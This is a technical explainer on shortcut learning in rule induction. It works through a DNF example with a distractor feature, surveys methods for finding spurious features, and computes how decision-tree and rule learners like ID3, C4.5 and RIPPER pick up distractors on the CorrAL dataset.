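# Shortcut learning in rule induction: testing whether a learner ignores distractor features

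## Rules, distractors and shortcuts

Rule induction is the part of machine learning that infers general rules from labelled examples. A program takes a table of labelled past cases and returns a rule for labelling new ones. In *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, Phua (2026) gives the example of a program that might infer from records of symptoms and diagnoses that fever with cough, or chills with body aches, means flu. A doctor can read and dispute such a rule, which is much of its appeal.

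Shortcut learning is a common failure of programs that learn from examples. The program bases its decisions on a feature that accompanies the label in the training data but plays no part in determining it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned little about pneumonia and instead recognised the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there.

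### A running example

In supervised classification, each example has a set of features and a label. The learner sees a labeled training set and then has to predict the labels of new examples. In the simplest version, every feature and label is either 0 or 1.

Disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a standard way to write rules over such features. A literal is a feature or its negation, such as A0 or NOT A0. A clause joins literals with AND, and a DNF rule joins clauses with OR. A rule gives label 1 when any one of its clauses is true, so the formula can be read as a set of separate rules (*Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, 2026). DNF can express any assignment of 0 or 1 to combinations of binary features.

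One rule of this kind sets the label to 1 when (A0 AND A1) OR (B0 AND B1), and to 0 otherwise. If the four features are independent fair coin flips, 7 of the 16 equally likely combinations satisfy the rule, so the label is 1 in 43.75% of examples. A fifth feature, C, does not appear in the rule but matches the label in a fraction q of examples. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994) introduced this formula together with such a feature, at q = 0.75, in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*.

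The formula is the *true rule*, which determines the labels. A0, A1, B0 and B1 are *causal features* because they appear in the true rule, so changing one of them can change the label. Flipping A0 changes the label in 3 examples out of 8, when A1 is 1 and B0 and B1 are not both 1. C is a *distractor*, a feature outside the true rule, so flipping it never changes the label. It is a *predictive* distractor whenever it correlates with the label in the training data. The share q is C's *agreement rate*, which is 0.75 in the eight examples below.

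| Row | A0 | A1 | B0 | B1 | Label | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One learner might return the rule "1 when (A0 AND A1) OR (B0 AND B1)", which is right on all eight rows. Another might return "1 when C", which is wrong only on rows 4 and 8. The second rule is a *shortcut*, a learned decision rule that relies on a distractor.

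When the agreement rate q is 0.5, C carries no information only if it is equally likely to match the label in both classes. Suppose C is 1 in all 7 positive combinations and in 8 of the 9 negative ones. It then agrees with the label in half of the 16 combinations, yet C = 0 guarantees that the label is 0. A feature with q = 0 is as useful to a learner as one with q = 1, because the learner can negate it.

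Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, observe that the field has no single formal definition of a shortcut and list three in use. Some researchers call a feature a shortcut if it gives high accuracy on data like the training data but fails when the distribution shifts. Others call it a shortcut if its correlation with the label is not causal. A third group defines shortcuts as features that adversarial changes to the input easily break. The causal definition suits rule induction best, because a rule that uses a feature depends on it even if no one has yet found data on which the rule fails.

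The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes spurious correlations, which are in the data, from shortcuts, which appear only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. A training set with q = 0.9 therefore makes a shortcut possible but doesn't show that the learner uses one.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a stricter definition, calling a feature "spurious" only if it carries information about the target that the core features lack during training, and carries no such information in deployment. C does not meet this definition because the four causal features fully determine the label, leaving C nothing to add. A learner can still use C because it does not start out knowing the true rule, and C is a single literal while the true rule needs four.

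### What the training data leave open

Now suppose that q = 1, so that C always equals the label. Five binary features allow 32 different rows, but each of the 16 combinations of causal features comes with only one value of C, so only 16 rows can occur. The true rule and the rule "1 when C" agree on all of these rows and disagree on the other 16. Because a rule can output either 0 or 1 on each row that never occurs without contradicting a training example, 2^16, or 65,536, different functions fit the data perfectly, and more data of the same kind would not eliminate any of them.

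Which rule the learner returns then depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, illustrate this using coloured shapes with the invented names "dax" and "fep". In their cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the name equally well during training, and the test item then combines the colour of one category with the shape of the other. The correct name depends on colour, so shape is the distractor. People have a well-established bias toward shape, so Dasgupta and colleagues expect most of them to go by shape and get the item wrong. People could not have learned from the training examples that colour was the right cue, so it is hard to call this a mistake in reasoning.

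The usual safeguard in machine learning is to set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the held-out part. This gives *same-distribution accuracy*, which is accuracy on new examples where the distractor correlates with the label as it did in training. It works well for detecting a learner that has merely memorised its examples, but it cannot detect a shortcut at q = 1. The held-out sample then consists of the same 16 kinds of row as the training data, so both rules score 100% on it however large it is.

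Geirhos and colleagues show the same thing with a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could solve the task, and pass a test on similar pictures, by using shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to random guessing once the experimenters controlled for it. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) examines the same problem in robotics, where models that turn an instruction and a camera image into a robot's actions can follow an irrelevant visual cue instead of the instruction. Ordinary tests keep each task with the cue that accompanied it in training, so the researchers have to pair tasks with each other's cues to see whether the model follows the instruction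 or the cue.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this situation underspecification, meaning that a training procedure can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance. If the procedure is guided only by held-out performance, the choice among these predictors is arbitrary. They found that changing only the random seed could produce models that behaved differently on specially designed tests.

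They separate underspecification from a structural failure, in which the distractor improves held-out accuracy. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The running example becomes such a case with a little noise. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random and C agrees with the recorded label 90% of the time, the true rule scores 80% and the rule "1 when C" scores 90%. Held-out accuracy on data from this source therefore favors the shortcut over the true rule.

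With clean labels and q below 1, the two rules give different labels to some examples, but there may be very few of these. The chance that n training examples include none is q^n, so for 40 examples it is about 1.5% at q = 0.9 but 67% at q = 0.99. The held-out sample may also contain too few. At q = 0.99 the shortcut's accuracy is about one percentage point lower than the true rule's, a gap that an experimenter could easily attribute to chance.

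### Conflict examples and environments

A *conflict example* is one where the true rule and the distractor give different labels, like rows 4 and 8 above. These are the examples where relying on C lowers accuracy. Many papers, including *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026), use the term "bias-conflicting" for these examples and "bias-aligned" for the rest.

The following table gives the expected accuracy of four rules a learner might return, assuming that the labels are clean and that C's mismatches are scattered at random over the combinations of causal features.

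| Learned rule | Same distribution, q = 0.9 | Same distribution, q = 1 | Conflict examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A0 AND A1) OR (B0 AND B1) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A0 AND A1 | 81.25% | 81.25% | 81.25% |
| C | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| (A0 AND A1) OR C | 92.5% | 100% | 25% |

The rule "A0 AND A1" is one of the true rule's two clauses. It misses every positive example that is positive only because of B0 and B1, but it contains no distractor, so it is incomplete without being a shortcut, and its accuracy does not depend on C. It nevertheless ranks last on same-distribution accuracy. The mixed rule in the bottom row is awkward in practice because it contains a correct clause and beats every rule except the true one at q = 0.9, yet fails on three out of four conflict examples.

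Experiments have produced gaps this large. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) drew handwritten digits with class-specific textures and trained simple classifiers on ten fixed image representations. When the texture always matched the digit in training, the classifiers reached an average accuracy of 0.987 on new images with matching textures. On conflict images, where texture and digit disagreed, accuracy was 0.005, and the classifiers predicted the texture's class 97.5% of the time. When the texture matched only at the chance rate of one in ten in training, the two accuracies were 0.617 and 0.589. The classifiers that relied mostly on texture rather than the digit therefore scored far higher on matching data.

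Data from more than one source can show whether a correlation is stable. An *environment* is a part of the data within which the correlation between distractor and label has one fixed strength. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine photographs of cows from two countries, each a separate environment. In one country 80% of the cows stand in green pastures, and in the other 90% do. The background predicts "cow" in both, but the strength of the correlation differs, while the shape of a cow stays the same. They object to the routine practice of shuffling all the data together before training, because this destroys the information about which correlations are stable.

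In the running example, C might agree with the label at rate 0.9 in one environment and 0.7 in another of equal size. Pooling the data gives a single rate of 0.8 and hides the difference. Measured separately in each environment, C's accuracy varies by 20 percentage points, while the true rule's stays at 100%. Pooling can even completely hide a distractor's relationship with the label. Phua generated training data in which each distractor agreed with the label at rate 0.3 in one half of the examples and 0.7 in the other, so its overall rate was 0.5 and it was independent of the label across the whole set.

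There is some good evidence that a learner can make use of such differences. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) inserted tokens into texts so that they agreed with the label with probability 0.70 in one training environment, 0.90 in the other and 0 in the test data. They also built two other kinds of shortcut and tested all three kinds on three datasets. A training method that penalises relationships which shift between environments beat ordinary training on the reversed test data in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but its same-distribution accuracy was 2.2 to 11.7 points lower. The method depends on variation between environments, so if C agreed with the label at the same rate in every environment, dividing up the data would reveal nothing.

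### Three questions for a tester

Testing whether a learner ignores C raises three questions. The first is why a learner would use C when the input also contains the causal features. It may depend on how well C predicts the label, or on C's *availability*, meaning how easily the learner can extract it from the input. Availability may well differ between a decision tree, which reads the features one at a time, and a neural network that has to find them in an image.

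The learner's behaviour may also change as q moves away from 0.5 and as the *number of distractors*, D, grows from one to several dozen. A learner that passes with one weak distractor may fail with thirty strong ones, so a result is hard to interpret without both q and D.

A high score on held-out data from the same source does not rule out reliance on a distractor, because every rule in the table above could produce that score except the one that is merely incomplete.

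## Deciding which features should not matter

A test for shortcuts starts from a list of distractors. In the running example, C is certainly a distractor because the rule (A0 AND A1) OR (B0 AND B1) does not use it. With real data, the true rule is unknown. A tester who counts only the features that don't help to predict the label as distractors will miss the ones that cause trouble, because those do help to predict it.

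### Strong and weak relevance

John and colleagues sorted features by what a learner would lose without them. A feature is *strongly relevant* if its value can change the probability of the label even when the learner already has all the other features. It is *weakly relevant* if its value can change that probability only when the learner lacks some of the other features. Any other feature is irrelevant.

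Their example has five binary features and the label X1 XOR X2, where XOR (exclusive or) gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. X4 is always the opposite of X2, and X5 the opposite of X3, which leaves eight possible rows, all equally likely. X1 is strongly relevant because no other feature can replace it, while X3 and X5 are irrelevant. X2 and X4 are weakly relevant because the learner needs one of them, but either will do, since X1 XOR (NOT X4) gives the same labels.

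No single feature in this example correlates with the label. The label is 1 half the time whatever the value of X1, so a screen that tests features one at a time would discard X1, even though it is the only indispensable feature.

X2 and X4 are harder to classify. If X2 determines the label, X4 is a distractor, but the two have the same relevance and no calculation on the data can tell them apart. Doing so requires changing X2 while holding X4 fixed, or knowing how the data were generated.

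In the running example, a feature's relevance is no better an indicator of whether it is causal. For the table, we again assume that C's mismatches are spread at random across the combinations of causal features.

| Training data | A0, A1, B0, B1 | C |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, q = 0.5 in both classes | Strong | Irrelevant |
| Clean labels, q = 0.75 | Strong | Weak |
| Clean labels, q = 1 | Weak | Weak |
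| 20% of labels flipped, C matches the recorded label 90% of the time | Strong | Strong |

The two categories happen to separate the causal features from the distractor at q = 0.75, but not at q = 1. There, C alone is enough to predict the label, so each causal feature is dispensable. In the bottom row, C helps predict which labels were flipped, so a learner that drops it loses information.

Causal graphs, which draw an arrow from each cause to its effects, show that this problem is general. The smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant for predicting the label is called the label's Markov boundary. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) explains that it consists of the label's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. If the label is a diagnosis of flu, the boundary includes the prescription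 that the doctor writes afterwards. Even a perfect feature selector would therefore keep the prescription, although changing it would not change the diagnosis.

In practice, feature selectors can miss much of the boundary. Wan and colleagues generated 3,450 prediction tasks with 40 to 1,000 features each, so they knew the true boundary for every task. Training on only the features in that boundary reduced the median error by 35% for ridge regression, which keeps every feature, and by 2% for LASSO, which already discards many. But at 200 features, HITON-MB, an established algorithm for finding the boundary, found fewer than half of its features on average. A tester who treated the discarded features as distractors would mislabel many necessary ones.

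### Correlations in the world and in the sample

Asking where a feature's correlation with the label came from helps in deciding whether the feature should matter. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates, using the task of telling waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Waterbirds spend more time on water, so the background is a world-induced correlate of the label. If all the waterbird pictures came from one photographer who signs them, the signature would be a sampling-induced correlate.

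The signature and the background need different checks. A second dataset from other photographers would probably expose the signature as a distractor, but not the background, because any representative sample of bird photographs will show waterbirds mostly on water. A correlation that holds across datasets may therefore still involve a distractor.

Whether the background of a bird picture is a distractor depends on the task. Someone sorting the same pictures by habitat would need the background, and the bird's features would become the distractor. The tester has to decide what the label should mean before listing the distractors. Some are then easy to identify, such as a patient's social security number in a diagnosis task.

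Sampling-induced correlations can also be deliberate. Attackers plant them to corrupt a model, owners use them as watermarks, and researchers use them to test robustness. C belongs to the last group, so its status as a distractor is never in doubt.

### The dispute over single words

Language is a harder case, because almost every word correlates with something. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose treating every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious in a language understanding task. The word "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because it can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. They therefore define a competency problem as one in which no single feature, taken alone, makes any label more likely than another.

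They also modelled how data collection breaks this condition. Suppose a word is equally common in both classes, but the person collecting the data rejects a share r of the negative examples that contain it. The share of positives among the collected examples with that word is then 1/(2 − r), which is 55.6% at r = 0.2. Collecting more data the same way leaves this bias in place but makes it easier to detect. The standard test statistic is z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25/n), where p is the observed share of positives and n is the number of examples with the word. For p = 0.556, z is about 1.1 at n = 100, which could easily be chance, and about 11 at n = 10,000.

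Gardner and colleagues applied the three-label version of this test to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Very many words failed the test, including "for" and "to". A model trained on SNLI was also sensitive to such words. Given a single word as input, it assigned the associated label 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points more probability for words with high z than for words with low z.

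The criterion does not carry over to rule induction in general. In the running example, the label is 1 in 62.5% of examples with A0 = 1 and 25% of those with A0 = 0, so the test would flag both A0 and C. Correlated XOR would pass, but few true rules are so evenly balanced.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, showed that the criterion fails in both directions even for language. He wrote a toy grammar for sentences such as "The pizza was not too greasy", each with a food, a verb phrase and an adjective phrase. Sentiment depends only on the verb phrase and the adjective phrase. The grammar pairs pizza with positive sentiment and sushi with negative sentiment with probability (1 + α)/4 each, and the opposite pairings have probability (1 − α)/4 each. At α = 0.5, three quarters of the pizza sentences are positive. Yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the sentiment,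 so the food is a distractor in the causal sense.

In this grammar, a word can also affect sentiment without correlating with it. If half of the positive sentences use a plain verb with a praising adjective ("was delicious") and half use a negated verb with a critical one ("wasn't disappointing"), and negative sentences are balanced in the same way, neither the verb nor the adjective correlates with sentiment. Yet changing either one reverses the sentiment, so this is again an XOR relationship. All three parts of the sentence are uninformative only if α = 0 and both balances are exact, and a realistic grammar would need far more such coincidences for all its parts to be uninformative. Eisenstein concludes that correlations with single words are nearly universal and that identifying the harmful ones requires domain knowledge. For example, a film review's sentiment should not change with the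 names of the actors, even if some actors mostly appear in good films.

His argument seems right, which leaves the word test useful only for collecting candidates. Even then, it would miss Phua's distractors, because their correlations with the label cancel out in the pooled data.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give a more precise test for each candidate feature, based on two probabilities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that changing the feature would change the label of an example that has both the feature and the label. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an example that lacks both would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores about zero on both measures. The word "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency, so even an ideal reader must use it, but only in combination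 with other features.

In the running example, five combinations of causal features have A0 = 1 and label 1. Setting A0 to 0 changes the label in three of them, so the necessity of A0 is 0.6. Six combinations have A0 = 0 and label 0, and setting A0 to 1 changes the label in three, so its sufficiency is 0.5. Both values are 0 for C. Only features with zero necessity and zero sufficiency belong on a list of distractors, because changing any other feature should sometimes change the output.

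Listing a feature like "not" among those that should not matter leads to misleading tests. To check whether a model relies on it too heavily, the tester has to hold it fixed and change the context, which can make the test harder in other ways. Joshi and colleagues tested a language model, RoBERTa-large, on sentence pairs that share most of their words but where the first does not entail the second. It was right on 56.2% of the pairs in a purpose-built challenge set and on 93.6% of similar pairs from the dataset it was trained for. The challenge set required understanding constructions that are rare in training, so reliance on shared words can't fully explain the low score.

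### When the best predictor uses a distractor

Following a feature that is clearly a distractor can still improve a learner's predictions. Suppose the causal features give the right label in 75% of examples and a distractor does so in 90%. Suppose also that both labels are equally common and that, for a given label, the two sources err independently. The distractor is then right and the causal features wrong in 0.25 × 0.90 = 22.5% of examples, while the reverse is true in 0.75 × 0.10 = 7.5%. When the two conflict, the distractor is therefore right three times out of four.

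A predictor that ignores the distractor scores 75%, while the most accurate one scores 90% by following the distractor whenever it conflicts with the causal features. The causal features never change the most accurate predictor's answer, but they do affect how confident it should be, since the odds that it is right are 27 to 1 when they agree with the distractor.

This result depends on which label the distractor copies. Suppose a benchmark computes the clean label from the true rule, copies it into the distractor C with 10% errors, and separately flips 25% of the recorded labels. C then matches the recorded label in 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of examples, but it adds no information about the label beyond what the causal features give, so the best predictor ignores it. A benchmark with noisy labels is hard to interpret unless its designer says whether C follows the clean label or the recorded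 one.

Following the distractor is fine if the only aim is accurate prediction and the correlation will last. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system built to classify film reviews benefits from using the word "amazing". But the accuracy of a predictor that follows the distractor always equals the agreement rate, so if that rate drops below 75%, the predictor becomes less accurate than one that uses the causal features.

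Relying on C is a fault if someone wants to know what determines the label, even if C matches the label a stable 90% of the time. A reader of the rule "1 when C" might try to change the label by changing C, and the label would stay the same. Most people who choose rule induction over a less readable method want the rule for a purpose like this. In the running example with clean labels, the true rule is always right, so C can improve predictions only while the learner has too little data to find that rule.

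Experiments show the same trade-off. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) compares a model constrained to follow a known causal structure with an unconstrained one. The unconstrained model had lower error on data like the training data but higher error once the correlations among features changed. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), models were trained on coloured digits, some with wrong labels. When few labels were wrong, models that did better on familiar data also did better on shifted data, but when many were wrong, they did worse. This fits the calculation above, since label noise lowers the accuracy a model can reach using the causal features.

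The accuracy lost by excluding non-causal features varies. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) describes a rule learner designed to select only causal features, and its accuracy was not drastically different from that of the ordinary version. Relying on a feature whose relationship with the label later changes can make predictions arbitrarily bad, however much training data there is. *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (2017) gives a case in which feature selection on the training data selects such a feature.

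### Searching for distractors that nobody listed

Domain knowledge covers only the features someone has thought of. Several methods search for other features, and they differ in the kinds of patterns they can express and in how they check that a model uses those patterns.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, search the dataset for phrases that predict the label. They fit a probabilistic grammar to the sentences without using the labels, parse every sentence with it, and rank the resulting phrases by how much information each gives about the label. For sentence pairs, the grammar generates both sentences together, so a pattern can be a substitution, such as "man" in one sentence and "woman" in the other. In SNLI, substitutions of this kind in the subject occurred in 1,235 training pairs, 91.1% of which were contradictions. In film reviews,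 the method found a known shortcut, numerical ratings in the text, and a less obvious one, phrases like "90 minutes". Of the 1,412 reviews with such phrases, 76.7% were negative.

Friedman and colleagues then checked whether BERT, a widely used language model, relied on these patterns. On pairs where one verb replaced another of opposite meaning, BERT was right 99.4% of the time when the label was the usual one for that pattern and 55.6% when it was not. The unusual pairs may be harder, so they also edited examples. In one edit, they gave a second object an adjective opposite in meaning to the subject's, for example by having black dogs play with a white ball. This doesn't create a contradiction, but in 71.1% of cases BERT labelled at least one edited version a contradiction.

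The method produces candidate patterns that a person still has to sort. Opposite words often make two sentences contradict each other, so many of these patterns are not distractors by the necessity test. The parser is also too slow for long sentence pairs, which excluded about a fifth of SNLI. The detection rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many shortcuts the datasets contain.

*DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) starts from a trained model and collects word sequences that are frequent in its training data and strongly associated with its predictions. It inserts each sequence into neutral contexts, which are pieces of text on which the model is close to undecided, and keeps the sequence if the model's average probability for the associated label exceeds 0.7. On one set of film reviews, this reduced 350 frequent sequences to 228 and then to 154.

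To measure detection, meaningless decoys such as "ten nine eight seven" were added to the training texts. Decoys appeared in 20% or 80% of examples, and 60% or 90% of a decoy's appearances were under one label. With both percentages at the higher setting, DISCO found the decoys on three of the four datasets, including all of them on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension set. The exception was SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences. Strengthening a decoy's link to the label helped detection more than increasing its frequency.

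It is less clear how far the models relied on the decoys, because the paper's abstract gives an 18.8% drop in performance while its results section describes the effect on test performance as minimal. The search also misses rare sequences, since it requires a minimum number of appearances, from 20 to 200 depending on the dataset, and the experiments covered only unbroken runs of words. Zhang and colleagues leave it to people to decide which of the surviving sequences are bad reasons. Four developers who tried this agreed completely on MultiRC, but for one model on SST-2 they agreed no more than expected by chance.

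*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) widens the range of patterns by having a language model propose them. The model reads unlabelled examples and writes each suspected pattern as a small program that returns true or false for any text. The pipeline keeps patterns whose association with a label holds in two separate parts of the data. It then looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different label, and checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label unusually often. For the patterns that remain, a language model edits the text to remove the pattern while preserving the true label, and the pipeline measures how much the classifier's prediction changes.

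On MNLI, a dataset like SNLI, ten patterns passed the statistical stage. The edits confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. One of the patterns was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of its label by about ten in the data, but neither model relied on it.

On two sets of film reviews, the edits confirmed none of the 13 patterns tested. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because sentiment words are central to the task. But an edit that removes "brilliant" and keeps the review positive has to express the praise another way, so the result does not show that the classifier ignores such words.

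A dataset of online comments, labeled for toxicity and annotated for mentions of eight demographic groups, gives a rough detection rate for UNMASK. UNMASK's patterns covered six of the eight groups and missed "male" and "female". UNMASK can find only features that a short program can express, so it misses others, such as topic and style. When several patterns occur together, the edits remove them all at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern.

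In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang use a neural network's embeddings instead of readable patterns. Embeddings are the lists of numbers into which the network converts each input before classifying it. For each class, they take held-out examples that the network assigns to it, some correctly and some incorrectly, and look for a few directions in the embedding space that are enough to produce that prediction for both groups. Features that the incorrectly assigned examples share with the correct ones probably don't define the class. Finally, they retrain the network's last layer so that these directions no longer predict the label.

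The retrained networks did much better on the group of examples where each had been weakest. Accuracy in that group rose from 22.0% to 75.0% on chest X-rays, and from 45.6% to 83.4% on a hair-colour recognition task where gender was the distractor. Retraining still helped when Zheng and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random ones, so an improvement does not show that the method had located the distractor. An improvement also does not give the tester a named feature to add to the list.

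It also needs examples that the network gets wrong. There was little improvement when the examples came from the training set of bird photographs, most of which the network already classified correctly. Held-out data would not produce revealing errors either if the distractor always matched the label there.

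## How tree and rule learners pick up a distractor

Decision trees and rule sets are the easiest learners to predict, because most programs that build them choose one feature at a time using a simple formula. A tester who knows the formula and the true rule can calculate in advance whether the program will choose a distractor first.

### Choosing one feature at a time

A decision tree classifies an example by testing one feature after another until it reaches a leaf, which holds a label. Finding the best possible tree is slow, so the standard programs ID3, C4.5 and CART build trees greedily. They pick the feature that looks best for the first test, split the examples by its value, and repeat this on each part.

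ID3 ranks features by information gain, which is the entropy of the labels before a split minus the average entropy of the two parts after it, weighted by size. If a share p of the examples has label 1, the entropy is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. It is 0 when all the labels are the same and 1 when they are evenly split.

In the running example, 43.75% of the labels are 1, so the entropy is 0.989 bits. Splitting on A0 gives two equal halves, with 62.5% and 25% positive examples. Their average entropy is 0.883 bits, so the split gains 0.106 bits. By symmetry, splitting on any of the other causal features gains the same amount. Suppose C matches the label 75% of the time in both classes. The examples with C = 1 are 70% positive, and those with C = 0 are 20.6% positive. Their weighted average entropy is 0.803 bits, so splitting on C gains 0.186 bits. Because this gain is larger,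 C becomes the root, the first test in the tree.

C and A0 tie when the agreement rate q is about 0.69, because A0 matches the label in 11 of the 16 combinations (68.75%). To beat A0, C only has to match the label more often than one causal feature does, which is much easier than competing with the true rule. C also wins when q is below about 0.31, because a tree can use a feature in either direction.

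Rule learners work in a similar way. *Fast Effective Rule Induction* (Cohen, 1995) introduced RIPPER, which builds a DNF rule one clause at a time. It starts with an empty clause and keeps adding the literal with the highest gain until the clause covers no negative examples in the part of the data used to grow it. It then prunes the clause, removes the examples the clause covers, and starts the next one. RIPPER's gain formula, taken from an older program called FOIL, multiplies the number of positive examples still covered by the increase in log₂ of the clause's precision, which is the share of covered examples that are positive.

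CART uses the Gini criterion, which replaces entropy with 4p(1 − p), as *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* (2020) explains. The table compares the gains under all three formulas, with FOIL's gain divided by the number of training examples.

| Formula | A0 | C at q = 0.6 | C at q = 0.75 | C at q = 0.9 | C and A0 level at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
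| Information gain (ID3) | 0.106 | 0.029 | 0.186 | 0.524 | q ≈ 0.69 |
| Gini (CART) | 0.141 | 0.039 | 0.243 | 0.626 | q ≈ 0.69 |
| FOIL gain (RIPPER) | 0.161 | 0.079 | 0.222 | 0.394 | q ≈ 0.69 |

C4.5 divides the information gain by the entropy of the split. That entropy is almost exactly 1 for both A0 and C, so the division doesn't change their ranking or protect the learner against C.

A learner can choose C first and still end up with a correct rule. Take 64 examples in which each combination of causal features appears four times, and C is wrong in one of the four. Ignoring pruning, RIPPER starts with C, which covers 21 positive and 9 negative examples. Adding A0 leaves 15 and 3, and adding A1 leaves 12 and 0, so the first clause is C AND A0 AND A1. Once RIPPER removes those 12 examples, B0 has a higher gain than C, and the next two clauses are B0 AND B1 and A0 AND A1. The final rule still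 contains C, but A0 AND A1 makes the clause with C redundant, so flipping C never changes the output.

### The CorrAL experiment

The running example comes from CorrAL, a dataset in which John and colleagues set q to 0.75 and added a sixth, random feature. It has 32 training examples and 128 test examples. Kohavi explains in *Corral*, his notes on the data, that he selected the training examples by hand to make the problem hard for decision trees. In the test set, each combination of the causal and random features appears four times, and the distractor is wrong in one of the four.

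ID3, C4.5 and CART all put the distractor at the root. Kohavi calls this the worst possible choice because the algorithm then has to learn the whole rule separately on each side of the split. The smallest tree for the true rule has six tests, while a correct tree with the distractor at the root needs thirteen. Each side also gets only some of the 32 training examples. In ID3's tree, one side was correct, but the other tested the random feature. C4.5's error on the test set was 18.8%.

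The distractor's place at the root doesn't seem to depend much on the hand-picked data, since the calculation above gives the same answer for the full distribution. The errors do depend on it, because with enough examples both sides of the tree would contain the true rule, and C at the root would only make the tree larger. CorrAL shows that a distractor can cause errors in a small sample, but not how often this happens in random samples.

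### Feature selection as a remedy

John and colleagues' remedy was to select features before building the final tree. In backward elimination, the program starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one whose removal most improves accuracy, or reduces it only slightly. It estimates accuracy by cross-validation, repeatedly training on most of the training data and testing on the rest, with a different part held out each time. On CorrAL, this reduced C4.5's error from 18.8% to 0%.

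Whether the remedy worked depended on the search method. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, also tried forward selection, which starts with no features and adds them one at a time. The simplest version kept only the distractor, C, and scored 75%. The same thing happens on the full distribution, where C alone is right 75% of the time and any causal feature alone 68.75%. Adding any single causal feature to C leaves accuracy at 75%, so the search stops. A0 and A1 together would reach 81.25%, but the search never tries that pair. A more thorough search, which can return to other promising subsets, found the four causal features, and ID3 then scored 100%.

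With C4.5's standard pruning, even backward selection did not improve accuracy. The search found the four causal features early, and C4.5 built the correct tree from them but then pruned it because 32 examples were too few to justify its size. The search eventually settled on A0 and A1 alone. Accuracy was 81.25% both with and without feature selection, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed that selection had removed the distractor from the root of the tree.

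The same study also tested naive Bayes, which treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the resulting probabilities, so it cannot represent the true rule. It scored 87.5% with only the four causal features and 90.6% with the distractor added, so feature selection kept the distractor.

These scores can be derived exactly from the full distribution. Without C, naive Bayes predicts 1 when at least three causal features are 1, so it misses the two positive combinations with only two 1s. With C, it predicts the distractor's value on all six combinations with exactly two 1s and is right on 75% of those examples. Adding C raises its overall accuracy by about three percentage points but lowers its accuracy on conflict examples from 87.5% to 62.5%.

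Feature selection of this kind therefore removes a distractor only if the distractor lowers same-distribution accuracy. At q = 1 it would probably do harm by choosing C over the causal features. Kohavi and John subtracted 0.1 percentage points from a subset's score for each feature, to favour smaller subsets when accuracy was equal, so C alone would score 99.9 and the four causal features 99.6.

### Parity rules

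Greedy learners do worst when no causal feature is informative alone. Suppose the label is A0 XOR A1, where A0 and A1 are two features. Each then has a gain of zero. A distractor that agrees with the label at rate q has a gain of 1 − H(q) bits, which is positive for any q other than 0.5. On the full distribution, a greedy learner therefore chooses even a distractor with q = 0.51 first, although its gain is only 0.0003 bits.

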